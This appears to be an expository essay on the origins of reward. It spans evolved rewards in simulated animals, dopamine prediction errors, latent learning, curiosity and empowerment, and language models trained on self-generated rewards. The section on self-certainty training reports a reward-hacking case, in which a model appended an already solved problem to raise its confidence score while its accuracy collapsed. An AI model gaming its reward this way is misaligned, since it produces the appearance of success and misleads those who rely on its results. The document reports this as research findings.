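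The size of the penalty matters too. Over ten steps, a drink avoids a penalty of about 0.4, which is less than the reward for a meal. If the penalty were ten times larger, a drink would avoid about 4, and the agent could score well by just standing at the water and drinking. Some candidate rewards kept agents free of thirst for far longer than the best reward did, but those agents ate too little.

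Agents did very badly with the simplest reward, which is positive when they are fed and zero otherwise. Singh and colleagues suspect this is because the agents start with estimated values near zero. If the reward is instead slightly negative at every hungry step, each action an agent tries soon looks worse than the ones it hasn't tried, so it keeps exploring. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best in a task like this, but it can change how quickly an agent finds it.

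Singh and colleagues point out that drinking helps an agent eat in every environment, so the reward reflects this, while the agent's learned values reflect where the food and water are in its current environment. Trained agents walk back and forth between the food and the water.

### Boxes and worms

In the second experiment, the food is in two boxes. When the agent opens a box, the box stays half-open for one step, and the food escapes unless the agent eats it during that step. In one version the boxes are empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so nothing an agent does in that time can add to its fitness.

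The best of 54,000 candidate rewards for this version gave −0.01 to a hungry agent with a half-open box and −0.05 to a hungry agent otherwise. A fed agent received 0.5 with both boxes open and 0.3 with one open. Opening a box therefore gave a hungry agent the smallest penalty, so agents spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, which an observer would have called play. When the food arrived, they immediately ate at close to their full rate, while agents with the best fitness-based reward still had to learn to get food from the boxes. The practised agents also ran between the two boxes, which takes less time on average than waiting for one box to close again, while the others mostly stayed by one box.

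Singh and colleagues later simulated a harder case, in which a bird lives on a 3×3 grid with three dead-end corridors and a worm is at the end of one of them. The bird can't see the worm until it gets there. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird plans with a model that it learns from experience, but the model bases its predictions only on the present observation. It therefore predicts worms at places where the bird has found them before, even if the bird has just looked there and found nothing.

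| Reward | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| For eating only | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 60.5 |
| Best combination found | 408.7 |

The best combination gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to a bonus for actions the bird had not taken recently. The bonus is 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in that state, so it is 0 for an immediate repeat and 0.9 after ten steps. It works because it makes up for the fault in the bird's model, and a bird that could remember which corridors it had just checked would need it much less. Researchers have built many curiosity rewards of this general kind by hand. Singh and colleagues also chose to include this bonus themselves, because they expected exploration to help, and the search found how heavily to weight it.

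They conclude that no sharp line separates rewards for needs such as food from rewards for play or exploration. Both kinds of reward predict evolutionary success, but they differ in how directly they are connected to it.

### Evolution without a score

These experiments compared every candidate on a list using a measure the researchers had chosen, which is very different from natural selection. David Ackley and Michael Littman had already combined evolution with learning in a 1991 simulation. According to Singh and colleagues, Ackley and Littman directly evolved secondary rewards, which an animal normally acquires by learning what predicts food. For example, a cat can come to find the sound of a tin opener rewarding.

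Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death*, did away with the central score. Their agents push themselves around a flat, walled world and eat food by touching it. Food gives energy, while living and moving use it up, and an agent has to eat about once every 500 to 1,000 steps to keep its level steady. Low energy and old age make death more likely, and high energy makes a child more likely. The child receives 40% of its parent's energy and a slightly altered copy of its parent's reward function, but none of what the parent has learned. The reward has two inherited weights:

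reward = w_food × food eaten + 0.01 × w_move × force of movement.

The weights started close to zero. After about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations, the food weight was positive for almost all agents in all five runs and mostly above 4. Weights that drifted without selection spread out in every direction.

Movement uses energy, so Kanagawa and Doya expected its weight to be negative. It was slightly negative in three runs but strongly positive in the other two, where moving may well have brought more reward than eating. Even a movement weight of 0.1 would give a reward of about 0.1 per step at full power, or roughly 100 over the thousand steps in which an average agent ate once. Kanagawa and Doya guess that the reward gets newborns moving before they have a first meal to learn from, although it can disrupt adults that already know how to forage.

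The rewards that evolved depended on the surroundings. In a smaller world, where food was easy to find, the weights hardly changed. Almost nothing evolved when the food was concentrated in the middle, perhaps because being born in the right place mattered more than learning. When the food moved to another corner after every thousand meals, the movement weight was mostly negative in all five runs. Rewards for poor or poisonous food were less stable than rewards for normal food.

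Birth and death are therefore enough to produce a taste for food, at least in a simulated world with two adjustable weights. The same rules led to opposite results for movement in different runs, so we should be careful about inferring an animal's rewards from its environment. Real animals evolved only once, and we can't rerun their evolution with less food to compare the results.

### Why people don't just want offspring

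The simulated agents learn slowly by trial and error. People enjoy food for its own sake, and their fertility fell as incomes rose in modern times, even though a rational person who could work out the consequences of her actions might seem to need only a desire for offspring and could treat food as a means to that end.

Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, explain this by the different information available to selection and to the individual. Over many generations, selection can build in facts that would be hard for an individual to discover, such as that fatty food is a good source of energy. The individual knows things that selection can't have built in, such as where the food is today. In their model, a player called Nature represents selection. Nature has information s and sets the individual's utility function. The individual has information t but doesn't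 know s, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility.

Two other designs would produce the same choices. If people were born knowing s, they could want only offspring. Rayo and Robson think this is unrealistic, since nobody is born knowing that her children will be healthier if their father's immune system is compatible with hers. Some evidence suggests that compatible mates smell good, which would lead her to the same choice without that knowledge. Alternatively, the utility function could list the right action for every possible t, but then people would be automatons with no reason to think.

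For example, suppose someone is deciding how much fat to eat. The best amount is σ, which nobody knows exactly, and eating x gives a fitness of −(x − σ)². Both s and t are noisy estimates of σ. Let λ be the precision of s as a share of the total precision of the two estimates. The best choice given both is x = λs + (1 − λ)t, but someone who knows only t and cares only about fitness will choose x = t. Rayo and Robson show that she makes the best choice if her utility is

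U = fitness − (λ/(1 − λ)) × (x − s)².

The second term is a taste for eating close to s, which lets her benefit from her ancestors' experience without learning what it was. If s is 8, t is 4 and the two are equally precise, the taste has a weight of 1 and she eats 6. If s is three times as precise as t, the weight is 3 and she eats 7.

Rayo and Robson add an anecdote that hikers on Baffin Island worry more about polar bears than rivers, even though rivers are the greater danger overall because there are so many of them. A built-in fear of polar bears does little harm, since there is rarely a good reason to approach one. But the decision to cross a river depends on local conditions that only the hiker can judge.

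Their utility function still includes offspring, so strictly it explains why people want food as well as children. They show only that such tastes would have led hunter-gatherers to the best choices, and leave open whether evolution took this route by historical accident. With contraception available, the same tastes may no longer lead to the most offspring. Singh and colleagues cite the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who found that someone who fully understood the world would do better, in evolutionary terms, by wanting only descendants.

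### Dopamine and surprise

Dopamine is a chemical messenger, and some of the cells that release it are in the midbrain, with connections to many other areas. Recordings from alert monkeys had found that these cells respond both to rewards and to other stimuli. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, proposed that the cells signal errors in the prediction of future rewards. This is the same reward prediction error that corrected the delivery robot's guesses. As a formula, it is

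δ = r + γV(next) − V(now),

where r is the reward and V is the estimated value.

Suppose a light comes on without warning and a drop of juice worth 1 follows a step later. Let γ be 1 for simplicity. At first the animal expects nothing, so the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. After enough repetitions, the light acquires a value of 1. The light now produces an error of 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, and the juice produces 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice doesn't come, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

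Dopamine cells behave much like this. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* summarises findings that they fire faster when a reward is better than expected, don't change their firing when it is fully expected, and slow down when an expected reward doesn't arrive. The match is clearer across a group of cells than in single ones. In rat recordings from *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus*, firing shifted in the predicted directions overall, but only 13 of 44 cells changed significantly after an unexpected reward and only 7 after a missing one.

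In this theory, dopamine corresponds to the error δ and not to the reward r, although people often call it the brain's reward chemical. A fully expected drop of juice has a reward of 1 but an error of zero. The theory therefore explains how an animal learns to value a light that predicts juice, but not why juice is rewarding.

### Rewards from bodily needs

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, explain reward (r) using the body's set points, which are the levels of water, energy, temperature and so on that it needs to stay close to. They define drive as the distance between the body's present state and its set points, and reward as the reduction in that distance.

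Suppose an animal is 3 units short of energy and 4 units short of water. Its drive, measured as the straight-line distance from its set point, is √(3² + 4²) = 5. A drink that supplies 4 units of water lowers the drive to 3, so the reward is 2. A second drink of the same size leaves the animal with 4 units too much water, which raises the drive back to 5 and gives a reward of −2. If the animal instead eats food that supplies 3 units of energy, it reaches the set point and gets a reward of 3.

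Keramati and Gutkin prove that seeking such rewards is equivalent to keeping the body stable. We can see how this works by writing D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on for the drive at successive steps. The rewards are D₀ − D₁, D₁ − D₂ and so on, and with a discount γ below 1 their total is

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

The animal can't change D₀, so it gets the most reward by keeping its later drives small, and the discount makes the earliest of these count most. Without a discount, the total reward over a fixed period would depend only on the first and last drives, so an animal could stay thirsty all day without losing any reward as long as it drank at the end.

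Researchers can test this account by changing what the body needs. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies it to salt, which should be more rewarding to an animal short of sodium, and connects this prediction to dopamine responses that depend on both taste and need. Experiments like these come closer to measuring r than recordings of surprise alone, but they don't explain why the set points are where they are.

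Older experiments suggest that bodily needs don't explain all of animals' rewards. Singh and colleagues describe hungry rats that would rather explore an unfamiliar place than eat, rats that cross electrified grids to explore, and monkeys that press a bar to look out of a window. The appeal of exploring doesn't seem to come from its having led to food in the past. Children explore very soon after birth, and exploration keeps its appeal without further pairing with food, whereas a learned reward normally fades. Set-point theory could add a set point for novelty, but it would explain very little if it added one for every new motive.

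### More than one signal

*Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals* (Schultz, 2015), a review, described dopamine cells as sending out a global reward signal, which suggests that many areas receive the same number at once. The more recent *Reward Bases* complicates this view by reporting that some dopamine cells track prediction errors for one type of reward more than for another. It also cites an experiment in which food and water delivered straight to the stomach raised the activity of separate groups of cells, with no correlation between a cell's responses to the two.

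Dopamine cells can also respond when an animal gets a different reward from the one it expected, even if the two are equally valuable, according to *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors*. *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons* reviews other work that links dopamine cells to the start and speed of movements. *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* discusses one explanation, which is that each cell computes an error from only some features of the situation, depending on its inputs. On that view, the basic formula still holds, but different cells apply it to different information.

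An animal with several reward signals may still have a single ranking of outcomes when it chooses. *Reward Bases* proposes a way to adapt at once when rewards change. A simple version learns a separate value for each type of reward and weights them by current need. Suppose a left-hand path has a value of 3 for water and 1 for food, and a right-hand path has 1 for water and 2 for food. A thirsty animal that gives water a weight of 1 and food a weight of 0.2 scores the paths at 3.2 and 1.4 and goes left. With the weights swapped, a hungry animal scores them at 1.6 and 2.2 and goes right, without relearning anything. The model has two learning signals, but each choice still depends on one number per path. Recordings can show what separate cells respond to, but we have to look at the animal's choices to tell whether its preferences fit a single scale.

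### Is survival a reward?

Hamidi and Deacon argue that the completeness axiom fails, partly because of how evolution works. In their view, an organism's ultimate goal is to last long enough to replicate. Nothing maximises replication, and an organism only has to do well enough. Grass and grasshoppers both manage it, and there is no scale for ranking one above the other.

But completeness is about how one individual ranks its own prospects, and a grasshopper never has the option of being grass. The evolutionary account of reward doesn't need a maximum either. Singh and colleagues say they care about rewards that give an advantage over others, whether or not any is the best possible, and Kanagawa and Doya's agents evolved a taste for food in a simulation that didn't rank them. The objection is stronger against the idea of a fixed fitness function, because how many descendants an animal leaves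 depends on the behavior of its rivals, predators and prey, which also evolve.

Hamidi and Deacon's other argument is about the drives within one animal. They accept that having several drives isn't a problem in itself, because a formula like Keramati and Gutkin's combines them into one number. But they argue that many bodily variables have lethal limits, so a drive works as a limit to stay within, as when an animal gathers food while keeping risk within a survival budget. This resembles the office manager's limit on average noise, which violated independence. The best policy may have to be random, such as foraging half the time. As with rock, paper and scissors, a Markov reward can't make a random policy the only best one, at least if the agent observes the full state.

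The best reply is that the noise limit caused trouble because it applied to an average, whereas a lethal limit applies to each life. A bacterium that dries out dies, even if its average water level across all the lives it might have led would have been fine. Death is an event, so a reward can depend on it. If an animal gets a reward of 1 for being alive at the end of the season and 0 otherwise, its expected reward is its probability of survival, which satisfies independence.

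Yoshida (2016), in *On Reward Function for Survival*, proposes a version with a reward at every step. The reward is the logarithm of the probability of surviving that step, so adding rewards corresponds to multiplying probabilities. A route with survival chances of 0.9 and 0.9 has a total chance of 0.81 and a total reward of about −0.21. One with chances of 0.99 and 0.8 has a total chance of 0.79 and a total reward of about −0.23, so the safer route gets the higher reward. This ranking can be wrong when the risk the animal faces is random. A fair coin toss between survival chances of 1 and 0.5 gives an overall chance of 0.75, which is better than a fixed chance of 0.72. But the average reward is about −0.35 for the coin toss and −0.33 for the fixed chance, so the worse option gets the higher reward. Yoshida proves only that the expected total reward is a lower bound on the logarithm of the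 survival probability.

So a single reward can account for survival, although the most convenient formula is only an approximation. Real animals might still use a rule of thumb that treats some risks as absolute limits, and their choices could then violate the axioms. Evidence for this would have to come from behavioural experiments, since neither the existence of lethal limits nor the variety of dopamine signals implies it.

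Hamidi and Deacon also argue that evolution doesn't fully explain where rewards come from. Rewards depend on set points that evolved, but evolution needs organisms that already maintain and copy themselves. They look for the starting point in thermodynamics, in a pair of chemical processes that keep each other going. One makes catalysts, and the other builds a container that holds them together. They acknowledge that they haven't shown how anything similar would start a process of selection inside a brain. In the simulations, rewards trace back only as far as the programmers' choices. Singh and colleagues counted meals as fitness, and Kanagawa and Doya wrote the rules for birth and death.

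## Can a system learn without an external reward? Experiments

The simulated animals evolved their rewards, but each still needed a reward to learn from. A more direct test is to remove the reward and see what an animal or a program still learns. A learner might need three different things: a criterion for updating, a reward, and a preference among outcomes. A criterion for updating is any rule for judging whether a change in the learner's beliefs or weights is an improvement. The learner may need a preference among outcomes before it can choose what to do.

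### Rats in an empty maze

In 1930 the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran hungry rats through a maze with 14 T-shaped junctions. At each junction, one turn led onward and the other to a dead end. Each rat made one run a day, as Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze* explains. One group always found food at the end, another never did, and a third found food only from day 11 onward.

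The rats that always found food made steadily fewer errors. The late-fed rats did much worse while the maze had no food, but on day 12, after a single meal there, they did as well as the always-fed rats. According to Macmillan's *Latent Learning*, Tolman concluded that they had already formed a cognitive map of the maze but had lacked a reason to use it, which he called latent learning.

The speed of the change matters. Suppose the rats had learned like the delivery robot, by correcting each guess with the next one. The first meal would have raised the value of the last junction only, the second meal would have raised the value of the junction before it, and the first junction would have had to wait for the fourteenth meal, on day 24. A rat with a map only has to find out where the food is. (Some methods pass credit back along a whole run at once, but they would also have credited the wrong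 turns on day 11.)

Critics replied that the maze was never free of reward. Tolman and Honzik took each rat out when it reached the end, which the rat may have liked, and rats will explore for the sake of exploring. The rats that never found food also improved a little, as one would expect if they were getting some weak reward. The late-fed rats might have been learning the right habits all along and only lacked a reason to follow them. Psychologists ran many variations over the next two decades, with mixed results.

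Rats can learn much more than their behaviour reveals, even without a food reward. The experiment can't establish that they learned with no reward at all, because nobody can remove any enjoyment a rat gets from walking through a maze. The rats also still had preferences. They were hungry throughout, and they made fewer errors only once the maze contained something they wanted.

### A loss without a reward

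The rats must have updated their maps by some rule. An obvious candidate is to predict what comes next and correct the prediction afterwards. Machine learning calls this self-supervised learning, and the next-word loss that language models reduce in pretraining is an example. For a text of T words (strictly tokens, which can be parts of words), the full formula is

L = −(1/T) × [ln p(w₁) + ln p(w₂ | w₁) + … + ln p(w_T | w₁ … w_{T−1})],

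where each p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. If a three-word text gets probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22)/3, or about 0.77.

The loss gives more guidance than a reward would. Suppose the model gives "tea" a probability of 0.6, "coffee" 0.3 and "soup" 0.1, and the next word is "coffee". Training pushes the score for "coffee" up with a strength of 0.7, and the scores for "tea" and "soup" down with strengths of 0.6 and 0.1. A reward of 0 for saying "tea" would not have shown that "coffee" was the right word.

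A model's loss ranks sets of weights, and the designer prefers the ones with a low loss, but the loss doesn't rank the things the text describes. If people in the training text order coffee 70% of the time and tea 30%, the model gets its lowest average loss, about 0.61, by predicting those frequencies. If it gives coffee a probability of 0.99, its loss rises to about 1.39. Training therefore doesn't favour coffee over tea. The model's predictions also have no effect on which text it sees next, so it can't lower its loss by making the world more predictable.

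This changes if the model can choose what it reads and receives the negative of its loss as a reward. It would then do best by choosing a book that repeats a single word. The loss, which was used as a criterion for updating the model, now also makes it prefer monotonous text.

A system can act without a preference. The simulated bird caught some worms by moving at random, and a pretrained language model can write by sampling from its predictions. The model's sentences look purposeful because the people who wrote its training text had purposes.

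### Rewards for surprise

In curiosity methods, an agent trains a model to predict what it will observe after each action, and its reward is the size of the model's error. It gets almost no reward in a corridor it has walked many times, so it goes somewhere new, where its model improves until the reward shrinks there too. If the agent were rewarded for low error instead, it would seek out whatever it can already predict.

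This reward is intrinsic and works without an external one. Evolution might select for something similar, since a novelty bonus helped the worm-eating bird. In 2017, Deepak Pathak and colleagues used this kind of reward to train an agent in the video game *Super Mario Bros.*, and it got through about 30% of the first level without any reward from the game. A year later, Yuri Burda and colleagues ran curious agents in 54 games and simulated environments with no external reward. Many of them scored well, partly because game designers tend to show new scenery to players who succeed, and because dying sends a player back to a screen it has already seen. But curiosity didn't always lead agents to pursue the game's goal. Two curious agents playing *Pong* against each other learned to keep the ball in play rather than to win, and their rallies grew so long that the game emulator eventually malfunctioned.

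### The noisy television

An agent rewarded for prediction error may never leave something it can't learn to predict, such as a television showing random static, because the error stays large however long it watches. Burda and colleagues tested this by putting a television in a simulated maze and giving agents an action that changed the channel at random. The agents took far longer to find the goal with the television there.

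One remedy is to give a reward for learning progress, the amount by which the prediction error falls. Suppose an agent spends an hour with each of three objects:

| | Error before | Error after | Reward for error | Reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank wall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar door | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Television static | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a reward of this kind in 1991. In practice, progress is hard to measure, because the agent has to decide which experiences count as the same activity, and random variation can easily hide a small improvement.

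Another remedy trains several models on the same data and rewards the agent when their predictions disagree. If a fair coin flip is coded as 0 or 1, each model eventually predicts 0.5. The squared error stays at 0.25, but the disagreement drops to zero. Pathak's 2017 method instead ignores parts of the picture that are unrelated to the agent's actions. This works for leaves blowing in the wind, but it fails when the agent holds a TV's remote control, because its actions then affect the unpredictable images.

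In random network distillation, which Burda and colleagues also introduced in 2018, a network with fixed random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to copy that output on the observations the agent has seen. The reward is the copying error, which is large for unfamiliar observations and shrinks with repetition. This doesn't require predicting the next observation. If the television switches at random among thirty pictures, the next one is unpredictable, but the second network soon learns to copy the output for all thirty. Static is still a problem because every frame is new. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where points are so rare that earlier agents had often found none, an agent trained on this reward and the game's score exceeded average human performance.

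### Skills without tasks

Curiosity sends an agent to new places but doesn't necessarily leave it with anything it can do on request. Skill discovery aims at a repertoire of behaviours. In *Diversity is All You Need*, from 2018, Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues gave the agent a random skill number z at the start of each episode. A second network, the discriminator, looks at the agent's state s and tries to guess z. The agent's reward is

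ln q(z | s) − ln p(z),

where q is the probability the discriminator gives to the right skill and p is the probability of drawing it. With four equally likely skills, a discriminator that can only guess gives the agent a reward of 0. If it is 90% sure of the right skill, the reward is ln 0.9 − ln 0.25, or about 1.28. Maximising the average of this reward increases the mutual information between skills and states, which measures how much an observer can learn about one from the other.

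A simulated two-legged "cheetah" learned to run forwards, run backwards and do flips without any reward designed for running. But the agent could score equally well by standing still in four different poses, as long as the discriminator could tell them apart. When Eysenbach and colleagues wanted a simulated ant to travel, they gave the discriminator only the ant's position. This choice reintroduced some of the designer's preference without adding an external reward.

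### Exploring first and getting the reward later

In 2020 Chi Jin and colleagues analysed reward-free exploration, a theoretical counterpart to Tolman's experiment with late-fed rats. An agent first explores an environment with no external reward. It then receives a reward function and must work out a nearly optimal policy from the data it recorded, without exploring further.

They proved that this is possible for every reward function at once. In a world with S states and A actions, the number of practice episodes the agent needs grows roughly as

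S²A/ε²,

multiplied by a power of the episode length, where ε is how far the final policy may fall short of the best one. They also proved that no method can do much better in its dependence on S, A and ε. An agent that knows its reward function from the start needs a number that grows roughly as SA/ε². Not knowing it therefore costs an extra factor of about S, or about 100 in a world of 100 states. The agent pays this because it can't neglect any part of the world that some later reward might make important.

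The agent does use rewards while it explores. To visit a particular state often, it sets a temporary reward of 1 for that state and 0 elsewhere, runs an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, and then moves on to the next state. These rewards don't depend on what anybody will eventually want. The theorem covers worlds with a manageable list of states, so we can conclude little from it about a robot with a camera, but it shows that an agent can gather the knowledge it needs before it has a preference. Someone still has to supply a reward function before the agent can act on that knowledge.

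### Preferences as expectations

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues developed active inference to do without a separate reward. An agent has a probability distribution over observations and acts to bring about the ones it expects. One objection is that such an agent should sit in a dark, silent room, where nothing can surprise it. Friston and colleagues answered that animals expect food, light and company, so a dark room would surprise them.

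Active inference puts the agent's preferences into its expectations. In its usual form, the agent picks the plan with the lowest expected free energy, which is the divergence between the observations the plan would produce and the preferred ones, plus a penalty for ambiguous observations. This is equivalent to maximizing the average of ln P(o), where P(o) is the preferred probability of observation o, plus the information the agent expects to gain. The first term works like a reward and the second like curiosity.

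The two approaches differ, though. Suppose an agent can observe everything relevant and its preferred distribution is "warm" 90% of the time and "cold" 10% of the time. A plan that guarantees warmth has a divergence from this distribution of ln(1/0.9), or about 0.105. A plan that leaves the agent cold 10% of the time has a divergence of 0, so the agent chooses it. The preference here is a target frequency, and as with rock, paper and scissors, a Markov reward can't make the mixture the only best policy.

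Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, also start from distributions, and they make the preference explicit by defining a goal as a ranking of distributions over sequences of actions and observations. The goal determines which differences an agent needs to represent. Someone who only wants to reach the park can treat every route there as the same, but if she also wants coffee, she has to distinguish the routes that pass a café from those that don't. This account doesn't assume that a fixed description of the world comes first and a reward is added to it, but it still takes preference as the starting point.

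### Keeping options open

Thomas Ringstrom's *Reward is not Necessary* (2022) goes further in trying to remove rewards. He argues that an animal meets new combinations of circumstances all its life, so nobody could have rated them all as good or bad in advance. He replaces reward with empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions can influence where it ends up. When the result of each action is certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different situations the agent can reach in a given number of steps.

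Suppose the delivery robot can reach eight rooms with a high battery, two with a low one and only the room it is in with a flat one. Its empowerment is then ln 8 = 2.08 with a high battery, ln 2 = 0.69 with a low one and ln 1 = 0 with a flat one. A robot that plans to increase its empowerment will recharge, even though it has no penalty for running flat. Ringstrom's agent makes such plans over long periods using reward-free functions that describe which goals it can complete from a given state and when.

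But empowerment still assigns a number to each situation, and the agent ranks plans by it. Although Ringstrom has removed the need to write these numbers by hand, the designer still chooses the rule by which the agent prefers some futures to others, and decides which differences between situations count. The robot would take good care of its battery, but it would deliver a parcel only if that gave it access to more rooms.

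### Language models that mark their own answers

Since 2025, researchers have tested self-generated rewards on language models. Many of these experiments use a method called GRPO. A model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer gets a reward, normally from an answer key. Training then makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in four is correct, the rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0 become advantages of about 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58.

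Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, replaced the answer key with the model's own confidence. Their method, Intuitor, uses a measure called self-certainty. At each step of an answer it calculates

−(1/V) × the sum of ln(V × p_j) over the whole vocabulary,

where V is the size of the vocabulary and p_j is the probability of word j, and then it averages over the answer. If a vocabulary has four words and the model finds them equally likely, the result is 0. If it gives one word 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, the result is about 0.43.

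They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 7,500 maths problems. These are its scores in per cent on a maths test and two programming tests:

| Reward | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Answer key | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Most common answer | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

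Training the model on its own confidence worked nearly as well as training it with an answer key in maths, and better in programming, which the model hadn't practised. Part of the gain came from learning to follow instructions. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B at first wrote repetitive nonsense in a chat format and scored 9.0% on MATH-500, but scored 53.0% after training on its own confidence.

The reward was easy to exploit in other versions of the experiment. When a frozen copy of the original model did the scoring, the model learned after about 100 updates to add an already solved problem to its answer. Its confidence score rose and its accuracy collapsed. Updating the scorer together with the model prevented this in the runs that Zhao and colleagues report. Training also collapsed when they used self-certainty directly as a loss. One likely reason is that a loss can make every prediction more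 extreme, whereas a reward only selects among answers the model has written. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) questions whether raising average self-certainty gives lasting gains, and proposes comparing certainty across answers and using the signal selectively.

### Majority votes

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) rewarded agreement among the model's answers instead of confidence. The model answered each question 64 times, and the most common answer was provisionally treated as correct. Of the 64 answers, 32 received a reward of 1 if they matched it and 0 otherwise. The model trained on the test questions, without their solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a contest of 30 hard problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B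 improved from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500.

The model can surpass its original majority vote because the provisional answer key improves during training, and practice on one question can help with others. On another contest, the AMC, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B finished more than 20 points above its original majority vote.

Voting can help even when the vote is usually wrong, because most of the rewards can still be correct. On AIME 2024, the vote was right for only 37% of questions at first, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. A wrong answer that differs from the vote correctly gets 0 even if the vote is also wrong, which Zuo and colleagues call a "lucky hit". Suppose that out of 100 answers, 17 give the same wrong number, 5 are right and the other 78 are scattered among other wrong numbers. The vote picks the wrong number, but the 78 scattered answers still get 0, so 78% of the rewards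 are correct.

This explanation is weaker than it looks, because a high share of correct rewards can go along with learning the wrong answer. In the example, only the 17 answers that share the wrong number have a positive advantage, so training makes that number more likely. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found this pattern with a small Qwen model. The model recovered solutions to some problems and solved new ones, but on others it failed to recover answers that its original vote had got right. The paper attributes these failures to repeated rewards for wrong majorities. Once the right answer stops appearing among the samples, no vote can select it. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried several safeguards, which modestly raised Llama-3.2-3B's average over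 four maths tests, from 24.1% to between 26.8% and 27.6%.

The method also needs a model that is already fairly good at the task. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), voting raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 60.4% to 83.6% on one set of problems. On another set, Llama stayed at 0.8%, and Qwen2.5-7B rose only from 1.5% to 1.8%.

### Rewards from coin tosses

If a model can improve with a reward that is often wrong, perhaps the reward contributes little. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested this with rewards that contained little or no information about the right answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 49.4% on MATH-500 and improved with all of them:

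| Reward for | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting an answer in a box | 13.8 |

The same rewards usually brought little improvement to Llama models and OLMo2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, and made some of them worse. Shao and colleagues also tried the TTRL method on several model families and often found no gain in models other than Qwen, although Zuo and colleagues had reported gains for Llama and Mistral models.

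Much of the improvement came from the model writing Python code more often. Before training, it wrote code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. After training with coin-toss rewards, it used code in up to 95.6% of its answers. If the extra code answers had been right at the old rate, accuracy would have risen by about 10 points, roughly half the gain. Shao and colleagues also raised the model's score by 15 points without this training, by making it begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python." The same sentence lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%, so code helps only a model that has learned to use it well.

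Random rewards can strengthen a habit even though they favour and penalise every kind of answer equally often. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, a safety limit in GRPO that removes the incentive to raise a word's probability by more than a set fraction at a time. With a limit of 20%, a word with a probability of 0.01 stops gaining at 0.012, while a word at 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching its limit, so words that are already likely have an advantage. Without clipping, random rewards did not reliably improve results, which rose or fell by chance.

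Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the MATH-500 test. Given the first 60% of each problem, it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a newer test, published after Qwen's training, neither model completed any problem this way. AIME 2024 and the AMC showed signs of the same leak, so TTRL's largest gains also call for some caution. Wu and colleagues also found that much of the apparent improvement only made up for an unsuitable chat format at the start. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue more generally that a model claimed to reason better after training should at least beat the untrained model with a few worked examples in its prompt.

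Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both explanations. They calculate that the effect of clipping is too small to act as a learning signal, although clipping makes the model's answers less varied. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models. Memorisation can't easily explain the gain in Llama, which could complete hardly any of the problems. But they also cite work by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards gave no consistent improvement. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) compares the competing accounts and leaves the question open, because the experiments used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

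The input text affects the outcome of training even when the reward is random. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a maths problem came before the string. The paper proposes training with random rewards as a way to measure what a model can already do.

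The evidence therefore suggests that the abilities came from pretraining, which had its own criterion, the next-word loss. In February 2026, Shao and colleagues added a warning to their abstract that large gains from random rewards may not reflect a real improvement in capability. Even correct rewards may change less than they seem to. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training with verifiable rewards changes which answers a model gives, but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally.

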